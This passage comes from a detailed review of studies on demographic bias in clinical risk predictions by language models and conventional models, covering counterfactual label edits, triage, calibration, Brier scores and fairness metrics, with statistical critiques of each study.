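| Overestimates risk for everyone | 24% | 20% | 4 points | 0.50 | 0.40 |

An auditor who treated every change in the estimate as bias would reject the first model, which is calibrated for both sexes, and approve the second, which underestimates the risk for men and overestimates it for women. Changing the stated sex has the same effect on the first and last models, although the last model's estimates are at least twice the true risk.

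A change in the estimate after the edit proves an error only if patients with otherwise identical records have the same risk in both groups. Even then, it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Many studies assume equal risk, an assumption that is often reasonable for race, less so for sex and plainly false for age. Testing it requires outcome data.

Edits are most informative in combination with outcomes. Write $\bar f_B(A)$ for the average estimate when the records of group B's patients state that they belong to A, and so on. The gap between the average estimates for the two groups then splits into two parts:

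$$\bar f_B(B) - \bar f_A(A) = \underbrace{\bar f_B(B) - \bar f_B(A)}_{\text{effect of the label}} + \underbrace{\bar f_B(A) - \bar f_A(A)}_{\text{effect of the records}}$$

In the earlier ward example, the model gives high-risk patients in B a 30% risk of death instead of the correct 40%. The label lowers the average estimate for B's patients by 5 points, from 25% to 20%. B's more severe records add 9 points, which leaves the observed gap of 4 points. From the edit alone, a researcher would learn only the −5-point effect of the label. With the outcomes as well, the researcher can calculate that O/E for B's patients is 1.25 with their own label and 1.00 with A's label, so the label accounts for the whole error.

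Averages can also hide the effect of a label. In the model that gives every patient in B a 25% risk, the label raises the estimate for half of them and lowers it by as much for the other half, so the average effect is zero. The effect appears only if the researcher reports mild and severe cases separately or averages the absolute size of the changes.

Many of the experiments also record a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. The result then depends on the cut-off, as it did with the ward's flags. With a cut-off of 50%, a label that moves the estimate from 49% to 51% changes the answer, but one that moves it from 5% to 45% doesn't.

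### Predicted deaths in published case reports

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, applied the method to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023 that newer ones have long since replaced. They collected 200 published case reports of patients who had died. They used only recent articles, because GPT-3.5-turbo could reproduce some reports word for word, presumably from its training data. They then had a language model delete the patient's race and the end of the story and write in one of four groups. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to complete each report by choosing between "Patient died" and "Patient lived". The share of "died" answers was:

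| Stated group | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 56.9% | 31.8% |
| Black | 61.3% | 33.4% |
| Asian | 57.9% | 32.7% |
| Hispanic | 59.4% | 33.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are generally too optimistic, and that GPT-3.5-turbo is most optimistic about white patients. But every patient in the sample had died, so each percentage is the share of deaths that the model identified, or one minus the false-negative rate. By that measure, GPT-3.5-turbo was most accurate for the versions that described the patient as Black.

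A sample of deaths can't show whether a model is calibrated, because a good model also gives low risks to some patients who die. The accurate model in the ward example gave an average risk of 25% to the patients in A who died, so testing it on those deaths alone would produce an O/E of 4, even though its estimates are right. A fair test would also need survivors. If GPT-3.5-turbo also predicted death more often for the Black versions of survivors, the label would be adding false alarms as well as correct predictions.

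It isn't clear that the gap between white and Black versions is real. Yang and colleagues report standard errors of 1.83 and 1.80 points for the two GPT-3.5-turbo rates. If the rates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{1.83^2 + 1.80^2} \approx 2.57 \text{ points}$$

The gap of 4.4 points is 1.7 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 9.5, so it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It is also the largest of the six gaps between the four groups, which makes it more likely to look impressive by chance. The GPT-4 gap of 1.6 points is about one standard error.

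The outputs are not independent. The GPT-3.5-turbo percentages match whole numbers of outputs out of 724 per group, and the GPT-4 percentages match whole numbers out of 1,810. These totals would fit 181 patients, with four answers per patient from GPT-3.5-turbo and ten from GPT-4. The reported standard errors are about what 724 and 1,810 different patients would give. Repeated answers about the same patient tend to agree, so each rate is less certain than its reported standard error implies.

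The comparison between groups may nonetheless be more certain than it appears, because the same patients are in every group and the differences between them partly cancel out. For example, if differences between patients explain half of the variance in the answers and the label affects everyone equally, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.8 points and the gap becomes 2.4 standard errors. If the label affects some patients much more than others, the standard error rises again. The right test would take the difference between the white and Black versions for each patient and check whether the average of the 181 differences is distinguishable from zero. The pooled percentages don't contain the information for it. (The article's text also gives overall rates of 62.0% and 28.8% for the two models, while the figures by group average 58.9% and 32.8%.)

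Yang and colleagues also asked for predictions of the length of hospital stay in 200 other case reports. GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a longer stay for the white version than for the Black version in 58.5% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that health spending per person in the United States is highest for white people, so the model may have picked up a real difference in care. If so, its estimates of length of stay could be accurate even though the difference in care is unjust.

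### How much a label changes the answer

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) made it possible to compare the effect of a label with the effect of something that should change a prognosis, such as a fast heart rate. They took 1,001 intensive-care notes from MIMIC-IV, a later release of the Boston hospital database, and cut each one back to what staff knew at admission. They then changed one detail at a time, producing 166,731 edited notes. About 25,000 of the edits changed age, gender or ethnicity, and the rest changed a vital sign. Eight models predicted, zero-shot, whether the patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges their length of stay in intensive care would fall into.

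The models received two descriptions of each patient, the full note and a short template with only demographic details and vital signs. In the full notes, changing a vital sign changed the prediction between survival and death in 4.4% of cases on average, from 0.6% for Meditron3, a medical model, to 15.0% for Meta's Llama 3.3. In the templates, the average was 21.9%. The estimated risk of death moved in the medically expected direction in 67% of edits to the full notes and 88% of edits to the templates. A single abnormal vital sign evidently affects the prediction less when the note also contains a medical history and a list of medications.

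The published results for demographic edits cover length of stay but not mortality. Age had the largest effect, with models predicting longer stays when the patient was described as older. Race and gender had smaller effects on average, but for some models and groups they changed the predicted range in up to 23% of cases. Vital-sign edits changed the predicted range in at most 11.3% of cases for any model on the full notes and at most 39.8% on the templates. Changing race or gender can therefore alter as many predictions as changing a vital sign, even though its average effect is smaller.

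Those length-of-stay predictions were barely better than guessing, though. Each of the four ranges contained about a quarter of the patients, and the models chose the right one 29% of the time on the full notes and 26% on the templates. A model with almost no basis for choosing between two ranges may switch for a trivial reason, so a high rate of changed answers is weak evidence that the model strongly associates race with length of stay.

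Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays when the patient was described as Black and shorter ones when the patient was described as female, white, or Asian and Pacific. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues treat this as a bias that matches known disparities in health care, but they describe the effect of age as expected. The edits alone don't justify this distinction. Predicting longer stays for older patients is reasonable because they may really stay longer, and the same would be true for Black patients if their actual stays were longer at equal severity. Researchers could check this using the actual stays recorded in MIMIC-IV.

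The models' errors across all patients were also much larger than the effects of the labels are likely to be. Only 7% of the patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right 93% of the time. On the full notes, the eight models averaged 62% accuracy, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 28%. Missed deaths can account for at most 7 of Phi-4's 72 percentage points of error, so it must have wrongly predicted death for at least 65% of the patients.

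### Race and sex together in emergency triage

American emergency departments often sort arriving patients using the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent). The level is a judgment about how soon someone needs care, so it depends on the risk of deterioration but isn't a probability. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, asked seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 to assign index levels. They wrote twelve versions of each patient's record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they removed patients with mostly missing data, 2,280 versions remained, covering 190 patients.

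For each model, the table gives the average level for the most and least urgent of the twelve combinations. The last column shows whether race had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Most urgent version | Least urgent version | Gap | Effect of race significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Native Hawaiian women, 2.384 | White men, 3.046 | 0.66 | Yes |
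| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women, 2.166 | American Indian men, 2.800 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women, 2.523 | White and Asian men, 3.095 | 0.57 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men, 2.886 | American Indian men and women, 3.181 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men, 2.811 | Black men, 2.895 | 0.08 | No |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women, 2.837 | Native Hawaiian men, 2.905 | 0.07 | No |
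| Llama 3.1 70B | American Indian and Native Hawaiian men, 2.458 | White men, 2.516 | 0.06 | Yes |

A gap of 0.66 is equivalent to moving two patients in three by one level, which would matter in a crowded waiting room. Llama's gap is also significant but is equivalent to moving one patient in seventeen by one level. Lee and colleagues write that white men were consistently the lowest priority in all the models, but their figures show this in only three of the seven, including one tie.

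Testing combinations of race and sex revealed differences that testing each separately would have obscured. GPT-4o mini rated white women 0.29 levels more urgent than white men, but gave Black women and Black men the same average rating. An analysis by sex alone would have found a gap of 0.11 levels, understating the gap among white patients and suggesting one among Black patients where there was none.

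Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the differences. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men fell from 0.66 to about 0.2. Race still had a significant effect in both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid prejudice against minorities, may have overcorrected and produced these preferences, but they didn't test this.

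They assume that race and sex should never change the triage level, because the guidelines for the index contain no rules based on them, but they concede that sex can sometimes be a legitimate reason. The edits can't show which of the twelve levels was right. In a separate accuracy test on a larger sample from the same Boston hospital, o3-mini, which hardly reacted to race or sex, gave 43.4% of patients a less urgent level than the nurse had, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. Disagreeing in this direction is more dangerous than choosing a more urgent level. Nurses make mistakes too, but a model that treats every version of a patient alike may still underestimate how urgently many patients need care.

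In the triage experiment, five of the seven models gave Black versions a more urgent average level than white versions of the same sex. GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death more often for Black patients in the case-report experiment, and most of the models in *DeVisE* predicted longer stays for them. These are all estimates of greater severity, which Yang and colleagues describe as a disadvantage for Black patients and Lee and colleagues describe as a preference for them. The effect on patients depends on how the hospital uses the estimate, since a higher one can bring faster treatment or lead a doctor to give up too early.

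### Associations without a medical record

Some experiments omit the patient's record to test what a model associates with the group alone. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this demographic prior probing in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, assess a person's risk of type 2 diabetes given only their race, ethnicity or gender.

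Some answers matched American statistics, in which diagnosed diabetes is more common among Black, Hispanic and Asian adults than among white adults. Others stated the opposite and cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On sex, the model wrote in one place that "women are at lower risk than men", which is correct for diabetes, and in another that "men are generally at lower risk than women".

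Chaturvedi and colleagues had switched off the randomness in the model's output, so the same prompt would always produce the same text and the contradictions must come from differences between prompts. If a small change in wording can reverse the association, an effect found with one prompt in any edit experiment may disappear or change sign with another. But the result comes from one small model and concerns written claims about diabetes rather than numerical predictions of death.

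Another approach is to alter the model and leave the text alone. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this because a model may behave well when a prompt openly mentions race but still react to it when the information is implicit. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct, whose internal workings are open to researchers. The method, activation patching, has four steps:

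1. The researchers run the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the internal values that it computes at the word "Male".
2. They take a summary of a real hospital stay and replace every gendered word with "patient".
3. They run the model on this neutral summary and overwrite the internal values at the end of the prompt, in one of the model's middle layers, with twice the saved ones.
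4. They repeat the process with "Female" and compare the answers.

They applied this method to 1,000 hospital summaries that mentioned anxiety but not depression, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. To check the method, they also asked the model to state the patient's gender or race in two of the four prompts. It named the intended gender about 95% of the time and the intended race about 78%, and it never named the opposite one.

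| Comparison | Internal values altered | Group stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 ± 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white | 8.25 ± 5.8 points | 4.3 points |

The numbers are differences in the share of "yes" answers. The two methods agree closely for gender, but for race the internal change had about twice the effect of the stated label (8.25 versus 4.3), as expected if the model partly suppressed its reaction to an explicit mention of race. However, the effect varied so much between the four wordings of the question that the two race figures may not really differ. Doubling the internal values may also have exaggerated the effect.

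The altered values clearly influence the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses its internal representation of gender, and to a lesser extent race, when it assesses depression. The experiment doesn't show whether the model should do so. Ahsan and colleagues cite research in which doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults, so a difference in the same direction could be accurate, too large or too small. They didn't check which of the 1,000 patients later became depressed, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how far the estimated risk moved.

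### Leaving the group out

Removing the patient's group from the prompt stops the model from using it explicitly, but the estimates can still be wrong for one group. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on real notes with and without the patient's age, race and gender, and compared the predictions with later diagnoses of diabetes. Their test set had 291 patients from MIMIC-IV. They matched patients who developed diabetes to patients who didn't by age, race and gender, so about half of each group had developed it. The table compares each racial group with all other patients.

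| Group | Flagged as at risk, details left out | Flagged as at risk, details stated | Future cases caught, details left out | Future cases caught, details stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −12 points | +4 points | −23 points | −3 points |
| White | +10 points | −6 points | +12 points | −8 points |
| Asian | 0 points | +9 points | +6 points | +41 points |

When the prompt left out the patient's details, including race, the model flagged Black patients 12 points less often than others, although about half of each group developed diabetes. It also caught far fewer of Black patients' future cases. Changing the race label couldn't have revealed this, because the prompt contained no label. Stating the details nearly removed the shortfall for Black patients but created a 41-point difference in favour of Asian patients. That difference may come from only a few people, because Asian patients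 were the smallest group in a small test set.

Adding demographic details reduced the gap between Black patients and others in the first hospital but widened it in a private American hospital, where most patients were Black. There, the model caught 3 percentage points more of Black patients' future cases than of other patients' without the details, and 13 points more with them. Matching made race uninformative in the test sets, so a model that raised its estimates for Black patients because diabetes is more common among them would look biased in these tests but might be well calibrated in the general population.

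Karim, Pias and colleagues, in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, removed the patient's group earlier, before training the model. Their method, DiffImp, trains the same type of model four times (with no demographic data, with gender, with race, and with both) and compares how well each version predicts death in hospital. They used vital signs and similar measurements from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III and eICU, which covers many American hospitals. They tested BERT, an early language model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, and two neural networks trained from scratch on the measurements, an LSTM and a small Transformer.

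Adding demographic data had no consistent benefit. The share of deaths that BERT identified rose from 52% to 55% in MIMIC-III but fell from 49% to 40% in eICU. The two models that weren't pretrained on language had larger drops for some patient groups. When race was added, the share of deaths identified in MIMIC-III fell from 79% to 46% for Asian patients with the LSTM, and from 90% to 60% for Hispanic patients with the Transformer.

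These drops involve very few people. About 2.7% of the 3,236 patients in the test set were Asian, and about 12% of those died, which implies roughly 11 deaths. The fall from 79% to 46% therefore corresponds to three or four deaths, and the fall for Hispanic patients corresponds to about three deaths out of nine. Karim and colleagues report that the differences in performance were not statistically significant.

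They also chose a new cut-off for every version of every model. For the LSTM on MIMIC-III, the cut-off ranged from 17% to 28%, so a drop in the share of deaths identified may come from a higher cut-off rather than worse estimates.

Finally, two training runs on identical data can produce different predictions. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the predictions that switched between death and survival when they added race or gender. They trained each version three times, so they could estimate the effect by counting the predictions that switch between runs of the version without demographic data.

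## General-purpose models tested against hospital outcomes

Several studies have compared the predictions of general-purpose language models with patient outcomes in hospital records. Companies train these models on broad collections of text rather than on one hospital's cases. The studies that report calibration give it for all patients together, and their results by patient group are mostly error rates.

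### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against a locally trained model

In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict whether inpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville would go home within 24 hours. They also asked the models whether emergency patients at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data would go to intensive care within 24 hours, a common definition of deterioration.

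The researchers drew 1,500 patients at random from each hospital's data and put each patient's record into a prompt as a list of fields. For the Boston patients, these included race, age, vital signs on arrival and the number of recent hospital stays. The model had to give a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct. In a second version, the prompt also included five other patients, most of them similar to the patient in question, with their outcomes. The researchers compared the model with gradient-boosted trees trained on the same hospital's records. This conventional method adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.

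| Model | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The tree-based models performed best in every comparison. Their calibration curves lay almost on the diagonal, while those of both GPT models were far from it. On the discharge question, GPT-4's Brier score was about 0.25, the same as answering 50% for every patient, and GPT-3.5's was much worse. These GPT models are old, so the result doesn't show how well current ones predict, but it does show how two common measures can mislead.

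### How the worse model got the better Brier score

On the intensive-care question, GPT-3.5 could hardly tell patients apart, but its Brier score of 0.060 was far better than GPT-4's 0.219. The explanation lies in how rare the outcome is. If $\pi$ is the base rate, and the analyst groups together all $n_k$ patients who received the same prediction $p_k$ and finds that a share $\bar y_k$ of them had the outcome, the Brier score splits into three parts:

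$$\text{Brier} = \pi(1-\pi) + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar y_k - \pi)^2}_{\text{separation of patients}}$$

The first term, $\pi(1-\pi)$, is the score for predicting the base rate for every patient. GPT-3.5 separated patients so poorly that its last term must be close to zero, so $\pi(1-\pi)$ can't be much above 0.060, and at most about 6.4% of patients went to intensive care. The trees had almost no calibration error, so $\pi(1-\pi)$ must be at least 0.042 and the base rate at least 4.4%. With an outcome this rare, a model can get a Brier score near 0.06 by predicting that almost no one will need intensive care, as GPT-3.5 probably did.

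By the same formula, GPT-4's calibration error was at least 0.219 − 0.060 = 0.159. The square root is 0.40, so its predictions were typically off by about 40 percentage points. Most of the error must have come from overestimates, because there were too few transfers for underestimates to produce an error this large.

A made-up example shows the same reversal. Suppose 5% of patients are transferred to intensive care. Model X gives everyone a 2% risk, so it has an AUROC of 0.5, a Brier score of 0.048 and an O/E of 2.5. Model Y gives a 60% risk to three-fifths of the patients who will be transferred and two-fifths of the others, and 30% to everyone else. It has an AUROC of 0.60, a Brier score of 0.20 and an O/E of 0.12. Y ranks patients by risk better than X does, but a hospital that used Y's estimates directly would expect more than eight times as many transfers as occurred. If it used X's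 estimates, it would expect fewer than half as many as occurred.

The five examples in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.517 to 0.608 but worsened its Brier score. For GPT-4, they mainly improved the Brier score, perhaps because most of the example patients hadn't gone to intensive care and the model lowered its estimates to match.

### Why uninformative models look fair

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4 was the fairest of the three models. They compared white patients with all others, men with women, and patients under 50 with older ones. They measured fairness by the average absolute odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and by the statistical parity difference, which is the gap in the share of patients flagged. GPT-4 without examples was fairer than the trees in all 12 comparisons (two hospitals, three patient groupings and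 two measures).

Both measures can give a perfect fairness score of zero to predictions that contain no information about who will die. The accurate model in the earlier ward example missed 50% of deaths in group A and 20% in group B, and it flagged 14% of survivors in A and 40% in B. Its average odds difference is 28 points and its parity difference is 30 points. If the ward instead flagged 40% of patients at random, it would flag 40% of those who will die and 40% of those who will survive in both groups, so both measures would be zero. Flagging nobody or everybody also gives zero.

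A model that is only partly uninformative gets part of the benefit. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the flags are random and raise an alarm with probability $r$, while the rest come from the accurate model. The false-negative rate in group $g$ becomes

$$\text{FNR}'_g = (1-\lambda)\,\text{FNR}_g + \lambda(1-r)$$

The second term is the same for every group and cancels in the difference between A and B, so the gap shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ times its former size. The gaps in false-positive rates and in flagged patients shrink by the same factor. If half the flags are random, the ward's odds difference falls from 28 points to 14.

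Random flags also reduce accuracy. The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag exceeds 0.5 by half the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, and random flags shrink this difference to $(1-\lambda)$ times its size. On the intensive-care question, the trees exceeded 0.5 by 0.394 and GPT-4 by 0.102, about a quarter as much. Replacing enough of the trees' flags with random ones to match GPT-4's accuracy would therefore remove roughly three-quarters of every gap between groups. Real models' errors don't follow such a simple pattern, so this is only a rough guide, but GPT-4's small gaps would count in its favour only if they were smaller than the gaps that remained in the trees' flags.

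Brown and colleagues write that fairness is hard to offer as a reason for using models that predict badly for everyone. They also suggest that the GPT models show small gaps between groups because they never saw the hospital's data, while the trees learned whatever biases those data contained. That may well be true, but random answers would also produce small gaps, and neither measure can separate the two explanations. Calibration by group would help, because random answers would not be well calibrated at every level of severity.

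The tally of 12 out of 12 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Brown and colleagues resampled the predictions 30 times and ran a *t*-test on the 30 values for each model. Resampling more often makes the result of such a test more significant without adding any patients. The intensive care sample contains only about 65 to 95 transfers, so the true-positive rate for the smaller of two groups may be based on a few dozen people. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-3.5 on these patients. It is described as fairer than the trees only by sex in the results section, but only by race in the discussion.

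The study also tested the models without demographic fields, which a hospital might remove to protect privacy. Removing them did not change the trees' AUROC for Boston patients (0.894) and barely changed that of GPT-4 without examples (0.602 and 0.601). With examples, GPT-4's AUROC fell from 0.610 to 0.530. Brown and colleagues worry that language models rely on demographic details. The GPT-4 results suggest that this depends on how the prompt uses those details, and other fields may also supply some of the missing information.

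### A test set with equal death rates

Choosing test patients so that every group has about the same share of deaths helps keep base rates from distorting a comparison of error rates. Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, did this with 500 MIMIC-IV patients. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Llama 3 model each patient's hospital notes and asked whether the patient would die within a year. The notes excluded discharge instructions, which can reveal the outcome by mentioning a hospice.

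Across the tasks, the models gave Black patients less favourable predictions than white patients. In the mortality example that Zhou and colleagues explain in detail, Black patients were 8.2 percentage points less likely than white patients to get a low-risk answer. Among patients who survived the year, the difference was 3.5 points. If both figures come from the same model and about half of each group died, the difference among patients who died would be about 13 points. In that case, most of the extra high-risk answers for Black patients would be correct, and the model would have missed a larger share of deaths among white patients.

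Equal death rates make the error rates easier to compare, but they make it impossible to check calibration. Far fewer than half of ordinary hospital patients die within a year, so a model with accurate estimates for them would seem to underestimate deaths in this sample. Like the matching in Chaturvedi and colleagues' diabetes test, the selection also removes any real difference in risk between groups that a model could rightly use.

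### Four prompts for intensive-care deaths

The largest of these tests kept the natural death rate. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, used the open model Qwen3-32B to predict death in hospital for 13,546 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 1,965 (14.5%) died. The prompt listed measurements from the first day in intensive care, including standard severity scores, and the model wrote a probability, its confidence, three key factors and its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts:

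- The base prompt only described the task.
- The fairness prompt added an instruction not to base the prediction on age, sex or ethnicity.
- The step-by-step prompt kept that instruction and told the model to go through vital signs and organ function before reaching a conclusion.
- The case prompt added a similar past patient whose outcome the model had got wrong, along with the right answer.

They also trained XGBoost, another version of gradient-boosted trees, on 31,607 other patients. The last column of the table compares each Brier score with 0.124, the score from predicting 14.5% for every patient.

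| Method | AUROC | Deaths flagged | Survivors not flagged | Brier | Improvement on a constant 14.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 0.806 | 72.5% | 73.1% | 0.110 | 11% |
| Fairness prompt | 0.791 | 70.5% | 69.4% | 0.111 | 10% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.785 | 63.2% | 77.4% | 0.110 | 11% |
| Case prompt | 0.873 | 85.0% | 76.4% | 0.100 | 19% |
| XGBoost | 0.866 | 72.4% | 84.9% | 0.084 | 32% |

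Unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the earlier study, Qwen3-32B clearly knew something about who would die. Its probabilities were less impressive, since with the base prompt they were only 11% better than a single number for everyone. With the case prompt, the model ranked patients about as well as XGBoost, and yet its Brier score was clearly worse. When two models rank patients equally well, the difference in Brier score probably comes mostly from calibration. (XGBoost's published precision of 33% doesn't fit its other figures, which imply 45%, so its row may contain an error.)

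Telling the model to ignore protected traits made its predictions slightly worse. With this fairness prompt, it missed about 39 more deaths and raised about 430 more false alarms than with the base prompt. Zhang and colleagues mark only the changes from the case prompt as statistically significant, but a small loss is to be expected, because age affects the chance of surviving intensive care and a model that ignores it has less information to predict from.

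### Missed deaths by group

Zhang and colleagues also broke down the false-negative rate by group. The bottom row of the table comes from the overall results above.

| Group | Base prompt | Fairness prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Case prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 11.9% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% | 35.5% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
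| White | 25.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 27.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| Other | 33.6% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
| All patients | 27.5% | 29.5% | 36.8% | 15.0% |

The study's main result is that the case prompt cut the gap between men and women from 8.3 points to 0.3, and the gap between white and Black patients from 5.8 points to 0.5. But the group rates behind these gaps are inconsistent with the overall rates. The rate for all patients is an average of the rates for men and women, so it must lie between them. The reported overall rate is 15.0% with the case prompt, lower than in any of the groups, and 36.8% with the step-by-step prompt, higher than in any of them.

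The published precision of all four prompts agrees with the overall results, so the mistake is more likely to be in the figures by group, which may use a different cut-off. Even the first two columns are not fully consistent with each other. The base prompt and the fairness prompt were tested on the same patients, but the averages imply that 63% of those who died were men with the base prompt and 41% with the fairness prompt. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the claim that the case prompt nearly removed the gaps is not reliable.

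The base-prompt figures are at least possible. The gap between men and women is too large to be chance, at about four standard errors if both died at the same rate. The evidence for a gap between white and Black patients is weaker, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 11 points. The model missed more of the white patients' deaths, which people may not expect.

The widest gap is between age groups. The model missed 32.3% of deaths among patients aged 60 and over and 14.3% among younger patients. It may have underestimated the risk for older patients, but accurate estimates can also produce a similar gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 younger patients have a 60% risk of death and the other 900 have a 1% risk, while 200 of 1,000 older patients have a 60% risk and the other 800 have a 7% risk. A model that gives every patient's true risk, with a cut-off anywhere between 7% and 60%, would miss 9 of 69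 deaths in the younger group (13%) and 56 of 176 in the older group (32%). Many older patients who die don't look like emergencies on the first day, so a cut-off in that range would miss them.

Calibration by age would distinguish these two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report the Brier score only for all patients combined. They could easily check calibration by group, because they have a predicted probability and an outcome for everyone in the test set. If women and Black patients died at the overall rate, there were about 880 deaths among the women and 300 among the Black patients. With a perfectly calibrated model, the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) would fall 95% of the time between 0.94 and 1.06 for women and between 0.90 and 1.11 for Black patients. These groups are therefore large enough to reveal any error that would matter on a ward.

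That isn't true for Asian patients. The test set included only 154 of them, of whom about 22 would have died at the overall rate, so even a perfect model's O/E could range from 0.68 to 1.47 by chance. The false-negative rates for Asian patients are also based on few deaths, and the 3.1-point difference between white and Asian patients with the case prompt is equivalent to less than one death.

If the figures by group are right, the fairness prompt also improved fairness less than it appears to. The gap between men and women narrowed by 1.3 points, but only because the model missed more deaths in both groups, with a larger increase for women. The gap between white and Black patients widened.

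Zhang and colleagues also compared the three main factors the model gave for different groups. With the base prompt, the overlap was 0.94 out of 1 between men and women and 0.82 between younger and older patients. They interpreted high overlap as a sign of fairness. But causes of death may differ between a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, and a model can give the same factors for everyone while its estimates are too low for one group.

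### An estimate lowered because the patient is Asian

The case prompt draws on a library of about 400 patients from the training data. Zhang and colleagues built it in two steps:

1. They collected patients whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, with about two false alarms for every missed death.
2. They had GPT-4 compare its predictions for each patient before and after changing one demographic detail, and labelled the case as possibly biased if the prediction changed a lot.

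For each new patient, the system looks for cases similar in age, sex and race, then picks the one with the most similar measurements. It adds the matched patient's record, outcome and bias label to the prompt. About 30% of new patients have no close enough match, so the model gets no case for them.

The bias labels come only from counterfactual edits, so they can't show which of the two answers was wrong. The library also has few patients from small groups. Asian patients made up 1.1% of the training data, so if the library has the same proportions, it contains four or five of them.

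One of the two patients whom Zhang and colleagues describe in detail is a 57-year-old Asian man. The base prompt gave him a 55% risk of death and the case prompt gave him 45%. The model attributed the reduction to past overestimates for non-white patients. It lowered his estimated risk because of his race, which Zhang and colleagues present as bias correction. If 55% was right for patients like him, the new estimate gives an O/E of 1.22, and a ward with a cut-off of 50% would no longer flag him. The reduction would be justified only if the model overestimated risk for Asian patients in particular, and 22 deaths are too few to establish that. An overestimate for Black patients would not justify it.

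The other patient is a 52-year-old Black woman. With the base prompt, the model's output listed being fairly young and female as factors that improved her chances, and put her risk at 32%. With the case prompt, the output left out her sex, and the risk fell to 22%. This drop is odd because removing a reason for optimism should, if anything, raise the estimate. Zhang and colleagues call the lower figure more accurate, but one patient's outcome can't establish which estimate was better.

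### Newer models in ClinicRealm

GPT-4's gaps may be small largely because it predicts poorly, but that explanation is weaker for later models. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 11 conventional models. Using notes written in the first 24 hours after admission, DeepSeek-R1 predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.91 and GPT-5 with 0.90. The best older language model trained for the task reached 0.88. Using tables of measurements, GPT-5 reached 0.81, while the best conventional model reached 0.94 with full training data.

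(The highest scores, up to 0.98, are for discharge summaries. Staff write these after the patient has died or gone home, so Zhu and colleagues describe that task as classifying documents, not forecasting.)

Zhu and colleagues write that the newer models, used zero-shot, were generally fairer than many of the conventional ones by age, gender and race. They name two measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact is the ratio between the shares of patients flagged in two groups, ideally 1, and equal opportunity compares the groups' true-positive rates. The main article gives no figures for either measure and refers readers to a supplement. Neither measures calibration, and the accurate model in the ward example would fail both, with a disparate impact of 0.4.

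Elsewhere the article gives a reason to be careful with the claim. Five clinicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen predictions, which came from the best language model on each of four tasks (death and readmission, each predicted from notes and from measurements). The predictions break down as follows:

| | Patient died or was readmitted | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 24 |

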